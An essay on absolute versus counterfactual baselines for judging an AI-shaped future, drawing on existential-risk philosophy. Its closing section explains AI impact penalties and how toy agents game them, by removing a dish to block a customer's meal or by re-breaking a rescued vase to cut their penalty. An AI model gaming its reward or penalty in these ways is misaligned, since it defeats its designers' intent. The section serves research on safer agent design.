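# Absolute and counterfactual baselines for judging whether an AI-shaped future is good

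## Two ways to judge a future

People judge whether a future with advanced artificial intelligence would be good by one of two tests. Under an absolute criterion, the future is good if its score reaches a set threshold. Under a counterfactual criterion, it is good if it scores at least as high as a specified alternative that did not happen, usually the course humanity would have taken without advanced AI. The two tests can give opposite results, because an excellent future may still be worse than the one humanity would otherwise have had, and a grim future may be better.

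Advanced AI here means systems that match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. It includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means systems at about the human level, and superintelligence, which Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, describes as AI far more intelligent than humans across the board. Bostrom (2026), in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, chooses not to define either term precisely because his argument does not depend on where one ends and the other begins. A comparison with a world without advanced AI does need a cutoff, because someone has to decide which systems that world excludes.

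### A future and its value

A future here means the whole course of events from the present until humanity and whatever succeeds it come to an end. A single date is a poor guide to a future, because two futures can look alike in 2100 even if one of them ends in 2101. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents a future as a curve over time, whose height, v(t), is the value humanity achieves at each moment. The value of the whole future, V, is the area under the curve, which equals its average height multiplied by its duration. A civilisation that averages 2 units of value a year for 1,000 years therefore scores 2,000, as does one that averages 20 units a year for 100 years.

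A value function assigns a number to a future. Ord's version, V, works only if value is roughly quantitative and we can tie each contribution to a particular time, then add the contributions up. Some moral theories do not allow contributions to be separated by time. For example, if what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, we cannot work out what one century contributed without knowing about all the others. Ord also points out that V leaves out any part of morality that does not concern value, such as an unbreakable rule, so a future can score highly even if it involves serious wrongs along the way.

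Some views covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* rank complete worlds without summing their parts. On such a view, a world that contains a crime and its punishment may be better than a world that contains the crime alone, even though the punishment adds pain. A ranking is enough for the counterfactual criterion, and it is enough for the absolute criterion too if one picks a particular world in the ranking as the threshold. Numbers make the comparisons easier to follow, but choosing a scale is a separate problem.

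### The two criteria

Let F be the future under judgement, B the baseline (the course of events with which one compares it) and T the threshold.

Absolute criterion: F is good if V(F) ≥ T.

Counterfactual criterion: F is good if V(F) − V(B) ≥ 0.

On Ord's diagram, V(F) − V(B) is the area between the curves for F and B, counted as negative wherever F's curve is below B's. A future can therefore pass the counterfactual test despite a bad century if later gains outweigh the loss.

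Both criteria are less demanding than classic utilitarianism, under which an act is right only if no available alternative would produce more good. A future can therefore meet both and still fall far short of what was possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the utilitarian standard with weaker ones that require only a satisfactory result or an improvement over the status quo. The absolute criterion tests for a satisfactory result. The counterfactual criterion resembles the improvement test, but it compares a future with how things would otherwise have gone, not with how they stand now.

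The two criteria also require different things of the value function. Adding 100 to the score of every possible future leaves the difference V(F) − V(B) unchanged, but every future that used to score between −50 and 50 now clears a threshold of 50. The absolute criterion therefore needs a scale on which particular levels mean something. The counterfactual criterion doesn't, but it needs a score for a second world that nobody will observe.

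### Four cases

The numbers below are invented, with the threshold set at 50.

| Future, V(F) | Baseline, V(B) | Absolute criterion | Counterfactual criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | Pass (60 ≥ 50) | Fail (−20) | Good but worse |
| 30 | 10 | Fail (30 < 50) | Pass (+20) | Poor but better |
| 80 | 60 | Pass (80 ≥ 50) | Pass (+20) | Good and better |
| 20 | 40 | Fail (20 < 50) | Fail (−20) | Poor and worse |

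The future worth 60 might be peaceful and prosperous, but with people having lost a valuable form of self-government that they would otherwise have kept. The future worth 30 might be cramped and heavily policed, but with AI having averted a war that would have wrecked civilisation. In the remaining rows, the choice of criterion makes no practical difference.

The verdicts conflict only when V(F) lies between the threshold and the baseline score. In the top row, 60 lies between the threshold of 50 and the baseline of 80; in the row below it, 30 lies between the baseline of 10 and the threshold. If the baseline also scored 50, the two criteria would never conflict. The size of this range therefore depends on how good the world without AI would have been. People who expect that world to flourish will find many futures that are good but worse than the baseline, and people who expect it to end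 badly will find many that are poor but better than the baseline.

The labels also depend on the threshold. If T is 65 instead of 50, the future in the top row fails both tests and the conflict disappears, even though neither world has changed. People who disagree about whether an AI future is "good" may therefore be disagreeing about where to set T, what B would have been like, or which formula to use. Evidence about AI systems helps answer some of these questions much more than others.

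### What "counterfactual" means

Before advanced AI arrives, F and B are both forecasts. Once it has arrived, people can gradually observe F, and B becomes a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.

The best-known account of counterfactual claims is David Lewis's. It holds that "if p had happened, q would have happened" is true if q happens in all the possible worlds where p happens and that otherwise most resemble the actual world. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, rejects this as a theory but uses it to show a difficulty. Suppose you helped an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub. If you had gone to the pub, would the next coin somebody tossed have landed heads? It lands heads in some of the closest pub worlds and tails in others, so it is not true that it would have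 landed heads, nor that it would have landed tails. Hájek extends the point to people. A small delay changes which sperm reaches which egg, and so changes who is born, who their descendants are and everything those descendants do. He concludes that there is no fact about how good the rest of history would have been, nor even a moderate range within which its value would have fallen.

If Hájek's objection holds for a trip to the pub, it applies even more strongly to a whole civilisation without advanced AI. The objection is strongest against a baseline that is a single detailed history with a single score. It has less force when the baseline is a range of possible histories with probabilities attached, and Hájek himself considers probabilities as a possible way to rescue theories that compare consequences. The baseline is then uncertain, so the formula needs more than simple subtraction.

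### Outcome, decision and responsibility

Both criteria, as stated, judge an outcome. Whether somebody decided well is another question, and whether somebody deserves blame is another again.

Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism* uses a medical example to distinguish judging an outcome from judging a decision. A doctor must choose between two procedures. Option A causes 10 minutes of pain for certain. Option B causes no pain with probability 0.9 and 20 minutes with probability 0.1, or 2 minutes in expectation. The doctor picks B, and the patient suffers for 20 minutes. That is worse than the 10 minutes A would have caused, but B was the right choice given what the doctor knew.

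A bad decision can also have an acceptable outcome. Hájek imagines a psychopath who considers connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that heads would kill billions of people. Suppose he does it and the coin lands tails. The world is then about as good as it would have been without the device, so the outcome nearly passes the counterfactual test, but the decision was monstrous. Likewise, a good future after a reckless launch of superintelligence would not show that the launch was sound.

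Responsibility also depends on what a person could foresee and on what other people then chose to do. In a case discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus crashes in a freak accident. Philosophers who judge acts by their actual consequences have to say that Alice acted wrongly, though some add that she was blameless. Others avoid this conclusion by judging acts by their foreseeable or likely consequences. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a woman is given steak knives whose pattern reminds her of something horrible her husband did, and she stabs him to death. He would have lived without the gift, but most people, and the law, would name her act, not the gift, as the cause of his death.

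Laboratories, governments, investors, users and many others would shape a future with advanced AI, and most of them could foresee little of it. That future could fall far below the baseline without any one of them being to blame for the whole shortfall, or end above it even though several of them had behaved badly.

Being unable to observe B limits how people can use the counterfactual criterion, but it doesn't refute the criterion as a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a criterion, which determines what makes something right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose. For example, the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best procedure may still be to buy an index fund. Hájek's objection is more serious than ignorance about B, because if there is no fact about B, the standard has nothing to measure against.

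### Where the question comes from

Researchers in several fields have had to choose between scoring outcomes directly and comparing them with a baseline. In AI safety, the choice arose from a practical problem with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. An agent carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study a remedy called an impact measure, which subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the world moves further from a baseline state. The baseline might be the agent's starting state or the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. They also mention an earlier proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to compare the world with one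 where nobody ever turned the AI system on. The same comparison for a whole civilisation is the no-AI baseline. The analogy is imperfect because some impact measures penalise any change from the baseline, even an improvement, whereas a future fails the counterfactual criterion only if it is worse than the baseline.

The theory of existential risk deals with the worst outcomes. Human extinction is the plainest case, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that a definition must also cover others, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship under which most future people live badly. One definition she considers is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by what would be lost if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly, so the measure itself compares two courses of events. This definition has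 odd results when applied after the fact. Helping somebody across a road would count as an existential catastrophe if it led, through a long chain of altered births, to a totalitarian takeover a century later. Greaves thinks this might be acceptable, because it does not imply that anybody should have spent resources on preventing the help. She also examines definitions based on expected value, which avoid the problem by relying less on the outcome and more on what one could have expected.

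The most familiar comparison comes from policy evaluation, where analysts judge a programme against what would have happened without it. Companies reason about AI in the same way. Microsoft AI, for instance, argues that the gains of the coming decades would be much harder to achieve without AI. Bostrom quantifies the comparison for people alive now. He denies that forgoing superintelligence is a safe default, since about 170,000 people die every day, and he likens the choice to that of a heart patient who must weigh a dangerous operation against a disease that will otherwise kill him. In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it goes well and medicine can stop ageing. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

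This calculation is a counterfactual test of the decision to launch. It doesn't include the threshold T, so it doesn't show whether the resulting future would be good in the absolute sense. Launching passes easily even at a 90% risk that everyone dies at once, because the expected lifespan is still 140 years, compared with a baseline of 40. The result is also sensitive to the inputs. When Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the same formula puts the acceptable risk at about 33%. The baseline assumes that life expectancy would not improve without advanced AI, an assumption he relaxes later in the paper.

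### The order of the task

Applying either criterion starts with scoring the future, since both formulas contain V(F). The absolute criterion then needs only a threshold. The counterfactual criterion needs a comparison world, specified closely enough that two people would imagine the same one, and an estimate of how that world would have gone. One can then test both criteria on difficult cases, where a criterion that looks sensible in a table may give an unacceptable answer. The last step is to decide what to conclude from scores that remain uncertain.

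## Scoring a future directly

An absolute score for a future means little without a scale. To set the scale, somebody picks one outcome to count as zero and another to count as the top. The unit is then a fraction of the distance between them, just as a Celsius degree is a hundredth of the difference between the freezing and boiling points of water. The scale doesn't determine how much value is enough, so the threshold T has to be chosen separately.

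Moving the zero or the top of the scale changes the scores in between, so both choices need a reason. Zero could be a universe with nobody in it or the early extinction of humanity. The top could be the best outcome that physics allows or the best that humanity could realistically reach.

### Seven classes of outcome

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, set out a seven-class scale. It covers all of the universe that humanity could reach before hitting a physical limit or the defended borders of an alien civilisation.

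| Class | Futures that belong to it |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value comes about |
| Weak Utopia | Below 95%, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid civilisations of ordinary human minds, whose lives are more fulfilling than ours and contain far fewer pointless misfortunes |
| Pretty Good | Below Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
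| Conscious Meh | Below Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of Strong Dystopia |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

The top of the scale is the best possible future, zero is an empty universe, and the life of a fairly happy person in 2022 is a recognisable level in between. Weak Utopia starts at an improved version of that life, and Strong Dystopia extends to the bottom of the scale.

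Only the 95% boundary is numeric. The others only rank outcomes, so a future could count as Weak Utopia with 90% of the potential value or with a tiny fraction of it. Soares gives rough odds that favour Weak Utopia for a world without superintelligence, if no aliens interfere. But he also expects that world to be orders of magnitude worse than one with a superintelligence that does what people would ideally want.

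A future's size greatly affects where it falls on this scale. Suppose a billion delighted people live on Earth at any one time for a million years. If the value function adds lives up, that future is far worse than one in which fairly happy people fill the reachable universe, so it belongs in Conscious Meh, even though most of its inhabitants would probably call it wonderful. Anyone using the classes as an absolute criterion therefore has to decide where "good" begins. This future counts as good if the threshold is an empty universe, but not if it is the bottom of Pretty Good.

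### A scale built from gambles

Comparing gambles can show how much better one future is than another. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give near-term extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Extinction here means humanity dies out and nothing of moral value replaces it. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

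To place a future F on this scale, we find the probability p at which having F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The gamble's expected value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so V(F) = p.

Suppose F is a peaceful and prosperous Earth. Someone who prefers F at p = 0.5, is indifferent at p = 0.6 and prefers the gamble at p = 0.7 gives F a score of 0.6. Someone else might prefer the gamble even at p = 0.05, despite the 95% chance of extinction, and would score F below 0.05.

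Scoring a future worse than extinction requires a different gamble, because no gamble between extinction (0) and the best feasible future (1) has a negative value. If extinction is exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of a dystopia D, then 0 = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × V(D), so V(D) = −4.

The method works only for moral views that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. On such a view, any two prospects can be compared, and if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Some gamble between A and C is also exactly as good as B, and adding the same chance of a third outcome to two prospects never reverses their order. The method therefore cannot handle a view on which some futures are incomparable, but it can handle one with unbreakable rules, as long as that view also ranks outcomes.

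Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly-great" if it scores above 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it scores above 0.9. Crossing either threshold adds no extra value, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55. A 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so it is better than any guaranteed future that falls short of mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some of those guaranteed futures would be wonderful in absolute terms. "Mostly-great" therefore measures closeness to the best, which is a much stricter test than what most people mean by "good".

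### Why survival may not be enough

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough, because a surviving civilisation could still fall far short of what was possible. The expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the average value of the futures in which it does. If the chance is 80% and the average value is 0.1, the expected value is 0.08. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 0.10, while doubling the average value of the surviving futures would raise it to 0.16.

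The case for a low average starts from a future that sounds close to ideal, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to live almost as they like. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth's environment has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Could such a world still have lost most of its possible value?

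A common-sense utopia could still fall far short of the best possible future if the people in it had made one serious moral mistake. Most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies that practised slavery, the subjugation of women or comparable wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. The utopia might be too small, if a galaxy of flourishing lives is worth billions of times more than one solar system of them. Its inhabitants might treat digital minds as property, and so leave a vast population much worse off than it could have been. Giving those minds full voting rights is also risky, because they could soon outnumber humans and end up running society, which would be a disaster if distinctively human values matter. Mistakes about wellbeing could be just as bad. If only conscious experience counts, a rich life of striving and friendship may waste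 resources that could have supported far more bliss. If achievement and knowledge count too, a universe of blissful machines would lack nearly all the value it could have had.

Serious moral mistakes are common and hard to notice, but whether one of them would remove more than half of the future's value depends on how the different goods combine. In a model by Moorhouse and MacAskill, each factor, such as happiness, freedom or diversity, gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the future's value is the product of these scores. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has a value of only 0.1, although its average score is 0.82. With five independent factors, the expected value is about 0.03. They use the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, to represent the best feasible future. A future at the 75th percentile reaches 0.034, so even a future in the top quarter may achieve only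 about 7% of the best.

That result depends almost entirely on multiplying the factors. If the same five random factors are averaged instead, the median future scores 0.5, which is about 58% of the 99.9th percentile score of about 0.87, so it counts as mostly-great. Multiplication is an assumption of the model, and the evidence for it is mostly analogy. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people whose lives go well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression may have an overall wellbeing closer to the median than to the best. That is plausible for pain, but it is less obvious that a happy and free civilisation loses most of its value by being culturally uniform.

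One objection is that common-sense utopia seems close to the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that such impressions are unreliable, because people routinely believe that one more achievement would make life nearly perfect, then get used to it and find room for improvement. Something similar could happen with whole societies. Moorhouse and MacAskill also admit that judgements about the value of the far future are easily biased when neither experience nor theory constrains them, and that caution applies to their own conclusion too.

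The argument concerns futures in which people make no more serious effort than today to bring about whatever is best. With more effort, people might steer towards a mostly-great future even if few possible futures qualify. Forethought's sequel, *Convergence and Compromise*, points out that natural selection produced flight more than once, although only a narrow range of designs can fly. "Most possible futures fall short" is therefore a claim about V, and forecasting that humanity will fall short requires a further claim about what people will try to do.

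### Whether value levels off with scale

A future's score depends heavily on whether doubling the resources that civilisation uses well also doubles the value it can achieve, as a linear view holds. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best. Filling the rest may not be enough either, because the best uses of matter and energy may produce far more value per unit than nearly all the others. A mostly-great future, on a linear view, therefore has to put most of the reachable resources to something very close to the best use.

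Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves point out that linear views strongly favour a 1-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over a guaranteed common-sense utopia within one solar system. This implication is uncomfortable, and many people will take it as a reason to think that beyond a certain point, more flourishing adds less and less value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a view on which value levels off usually doesn't make a good score easier to get. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including any alien civilisations, humanity contributes only a tiny part of the total. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice the view behaves like a linear one.

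The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. It then matters whether one subtracts the bad from the good before or after applying the curve. Take the curve x/(x + 1), which rises towards 1 without reaching it, and compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bad.

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad | Better future |
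|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract, then apply the curve | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 | The larger one |
| Apply the curve to each, then subtract | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 | The purer one |

Applying the curve to good and bad separately lets small amounts of bad greatly reduce a future's value. If one solar system of flourishing gets halfway to the upper limit, one solar system of misery gets halfway to the lower limit, and a civilisation that has filled the universe with happy people can't compensate for it. Subtracting the bad from the good first gives small amounts of bad much less weight, but it allows sudden jumps in value. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad, the total is as good as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star then makes it a mostly-great future.

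Moorhouse and MacAskill treat that jump as a serious defect. They conclude that a great future is easy to reach on only a few views, and that those forgiving views are not very plausible. However, the 1-in-100,000 gamble is also hard to accept. A reader who finds it worse than the jump has a reason to give the forgiving views more weight than Moorhouse and MacAskill do, and to be more optimistic about how common great futures are.

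### Disagreement about the value function

Soares and Bensinger's classes don't include a value function, so people who use them must decide for themselves what makes a future good. One proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", is to use what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. This avoids building today's mistakes into V. But it leaves open whose wishes count, how to weigh them and whether they would agree, and nobody can yet carry out the extrapolation.

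The disagreement can change a score by several orders of magnitude. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a score of 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two views with an upper limit. If all three views are equally likely to be right, the average is about 0.53, and common-sense utopia just qualifies as mostly-great.

Taking that average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is implausible, and that the linear view should count for more under better ways of comparing moral views. If it is given enough extra weight, the same future fails.

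### Existential catastrophe as a threshold

In much of the literature on existential risk, writers judge only whether a future is bad enough to count as a catastrophe and don't give it an exact score. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. An existential catastrophe occurs when either happens. He calls an outcome "OK" if it avoids existential catastrophe, which is an absolute criterion with a single threshold. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an OK outcome.

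Humanity can fail Bostrom's test without dying out. It may stagnate forever below technological maturity, when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. It may reach maturity in a way that is "dismally" flawed and beyond repair, for example if unconscious machines replace people and build a wealthy civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. Or it may start well and be ruined later.

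Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, found a gap in this definition. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. If the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event that people want to prevent. If it is one, and humanity later escapes, then the loss of potential wasn't permanent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

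In an invented example, the expected value of the future is 0.5 before the takeover. Life under the regime is worth nothing, but humanity has a 1% chance of escaping and regaining a future worth 0.5. The takeover therefore reduces expected value to 0.005, a loss of 99%. If the regime later closes off the escape route, expected value falls to zero, which is a second existential catastrophe. If humanity does escape, expected value returns to 0.5. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe and suggest that the origin of life may have been one.

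"Potential" is harder to calculate. Greaves considers defining it as the value of the best future that remains possible, but a regime that humanity has a 1% chance of escaping still leaves that future possible, and so destroys no potential. She also considers defining it as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can, but this excludes the cases people worry about, such as a permanent dictatorship, because they involve humanity acting badly. She concludes that "potential" makes most sense as expected value, which makes the two definitions nearly equivalent.

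### Hidden comparisons

None of these measures depends only on the future being judged. Bostrom calculates the loss from a catastrophe as the value that would have come to exist without it, and he calls a flawed future dismal when it achieves only a small part of what humanity could otherwise have achieved. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that this compares humanity with its most optimistic potential, so even failing to achieve something extremely good counts as a catastrophe.

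The comparison can produce harsh verdicts. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there will be at least 10^16 more lives of normal length. If future minds run on computers throughout the accessible universe, the number could be 10^52. A billion years of secure and happy life on Earth would contain about one life for every 10^36 that were possible. Under Bostrom's definition, this future would be an existential catastrophe, however good the lives in it were, because civilisation would stop short of technological maturity. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, describes Bostrom's definitions, and similar ones based on expected value, as techno-utopian. The label fits this case because the verdict depends on space settlement and digital minds being both possible and valuable.

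A definition of catastrophe based on expected value measures loss from an average outcome rather than the best one, so whether an event qualifies depends on how hopeful people were beforehand. A fall in expected value from 0.9 to 0.4 is a loss of 56%, while a fall from 0.10 to 0.09 is a loss of only 10%, although the second world ends up much worse. Greaves says that the "large fraction" of expected value that must be lost might reasonably mean 50% or 90%, and at 50% only the first fall is an existential catastrophe. The result also depends on the date from which the loss is measured. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everybody has known about it since, expectations in 2023 already include it, so it causes no loss when measured from 2023. Greaves suggests using the probabilities that held before the event.

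The gamble scale compares a future with both extinction and the best feasible future. Suppose that, in some raw unit, extinction is worth 0, a future F is worth 80, and the best feasible future is worth 100. F then scores 0.8. If advanced AI raises the value of the best feasible future to 10,000, F's score falls to 0.008, although nothing in F has changed.

Nobody knows where the top of the scale is, and new discoveries can change our estimate of it. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe within humanity's reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, that discovery cut the score of every future confined to Earth by the same factor.

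These comparisons still differ from the one in the counterfactual criterion. They measure any future against two fixed points, extinction and the best feasible future, rather than against a guess about what would have happened without advanced AI.

A standard that doesn't refer to alternatives would have to describe a level directly, such as lives at least as good as that of a fairly happy person in 2022. Non-comparative accounts of harm have the same structure, since they count some conditions as bad for a person whatever the alternative was. A standard of this kind doesn't change when astronomers or engineers discover something new, but it also doesn't account for how much more was possible.

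### What a pass mark can hide

A future that scores 0.55 on the gamble scale counts as mostly-great, but it still loses 45% of the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future. If the best feasible future contains 10^52 lives and value is proportional to their number, that loss is equivalent to 4.5 × 10^51 lives, far more than could ever be lived on Earth. Raising the threshold to 0.9 excludes this future, but also excludes many others that people would be delighted to live in. Reporting the score alongside the verdict at least shows how large the loss is.

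Some losses go uncounted because humanity recovers from them. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for setting the bar so high that disasters can cause mass suffering worldwide without counting as existential. Greaves gives an extreme example, in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century, tortures them all and dies, after which history continues as before. A definition based on expected value counts this as an existential catastrophe if there are enough victims. Her preferred definition excludes it by also requiring the loss to be permanent. She regards the case as unrealistic and wants the term to focus attention on real dangers. That is reasonable for a research field setting its priorities, but a judgement of a whole future has to include the victims' suffering.

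### What an early observer could see

An observer in 2060 would see only the beginning of a future. If civilisation lasts a million years, 50 years are 0.005% of it. Bostrom points out that because nothing travels faster than light, a technologically mature civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use. He therefore recommends judging early conditions by whether they give a good prospect of a large total value, and putting little weight on how much value the early years produce.

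The observer could still tell whether humanity had survived. Statisticians could count the people alive, measure how long they live and assess whether they live at least as well as a fairly happy person did in 2022. That would be enough to apply a fixed standard to the period so far.

Conditions for the longer run are harder to measure, but some of them show up in laws and institutions. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* gives a provisional list, which includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, organising public deliberation so that better arguments win over time, and maintaining enough stability to protect these arrangements. An observer could check, for example, whether voters can still remove a government or whether a small group has already claimed the resources of other star systems. Nobody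 knows how strongly these conditions predict V, since nobody has observed a civilisation's whole history.

Even a careful observer could miss the most important fact about a future. Greaves describes a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably expects to overthrow the regime, and their descendants may go on expecting to for the rest of history. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn of a different kind of loss, in which people engineer their own preferences and their children's so that they are highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. A survey of life satisfaction would reveal the misery under the dictatorship but not that the dictatorship was permanent, and it would reveal no problem in the contented society.

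## What AI impact measures show about choosing a baseline

AI safety researchers needed baselines to design agents that would avoid damage no designer had thought to forbid. Between 2017 and 2021 they proposed several, tested some in small simulated worlds, and found that each could reward unwanted behaviour. In the simplest of these worlds, a program could compute exactly what would have happened otherwise, so the failures came from the choice of baseline rather than from difficulty in estimating it.

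### The penalised reward

With the impact penalty that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at every time step:

total reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d quantifies the difference between the two states, and the weight β sets how much that difference counts against the task reward.

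The weight β matters because some tasks require lasting changes, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. Suppose that the omelette earns an agent 50 points, that walking through a vase instead of around it saves 1 point, and that breaking either the eggs or the vase counts as a deviation of 5. If β is 1, the agent makes the omelette, for 50 − 5 = 45 points, and walks around the vase. If β is 20, the penalty for breaking the eggs is 100 points, so it makes no omelette. If β is 0.1, the penalty for breaking the vase is half a point, so the agent walks through it.

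A designer could start with a weight on the impact penalty so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that this may be unsafe with a powerful system, because the range of useful weights could be so narrow that a single step down takes the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

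### Measuring the deviation

Choosing a baseline is separate from choosing how to measure deviation from it, and Krakovna and colleagues traced different failures to each choice. The simplest measure they consider, unreachability, is the difficulty of getting from the actual state back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as there is no way back, so an agent that has broken one of a hundred vases gets no further penalty for breaking the rest.

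Relative reachability, their own proposal, takes the size of the damage into account. Let R(s, x) measure how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. If the quickest route takes n steps, R(s, x) = γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1, and if there is no route, R(s, x) = 0. In a world with N possible states:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0), summed over every state x

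Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Suppose a world has 10 states, all reachable in the baseline, and γ is 1, so that only the existence of a route matters. Pushing a box somewhere that makes one state unreachable gives a penalty of 0.1, and pushing it into a corner that makes four unreachable gives 0.4. If the baseline state is among those lost, the unreachability measure gives a penalty of 1 in both cases.

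Attainable utility is a broader measure, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, apply to a set of possible goals. If there are M goals, and U(s, g) is the most reward the agent could earn on goal g starting from state s, a simple version is:

d(s, s′) = (1/M) × Σ |U(s′, g) − U(s, g)|, summed over every goal g

The vertical bars mean that a gain counts as much as a loss. An action that raises what the agent could earn on a goal from 5 to 8 gets the same penalty as one that lowers it from 8 to 5. Either measure can use this "absolute" form or the "truncated" form in the previous formula, which counts only losses and so is closer to the counterfactual criterion.

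Both forms measure how much changes, and designers must add information to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. A penalty on all change would also discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so didn't interfere with its task. Designers can build their preferences into the goals that attainable utility uses, but then they have to specify what they value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

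### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began acting, held fixed. It is easy to record, and it works well when only the agent changes anything. In a world that changes by itself, the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause, even the movement of a clock's hands.

Krakovna and colleagues used a toy environment, a sushi restaurant, to show where this can lead. A dish travels along a conveyor belt to a customer, who eats it. The agent can then no longer reach any state in which the dish exists, so its penalty rises. It can avoid the higher penalty by taking the dish off the belt, but then the customer gets no meal. This is called interference because the agent blocks a change that would have happened anyway, so as to stay close to a fixed baseline.

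The inaction baseline is the world as it would have developed had the agent never acted. It removes that incentive because the customer eats in that world too. But it fails in a different way in a second example, where a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off.

In the baseline world the vase breaks, so after the rescue the actual world differs from the baseline at every step. Suppose the agent gets 50 points for the rescue, loses 1 point for each step at which the two worlds differ, and has 15 steps left. If it leaves the vase in safety, it ends with 50 − 15 = 35 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after 4 steps, the worlds match again and the agent ends with 50 − 4 = 46 points. Because it keeps the reward for the rescue either way, the agent scores higher by destroying the vase,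 a behavior called offsetting.

To remove this incentive, Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it is penalized once for the difference. At the next step, the baseline already has the vase off the belt, so the agent gets no penalty for doing nothing and can't reduce its penalty by putting the vase back.

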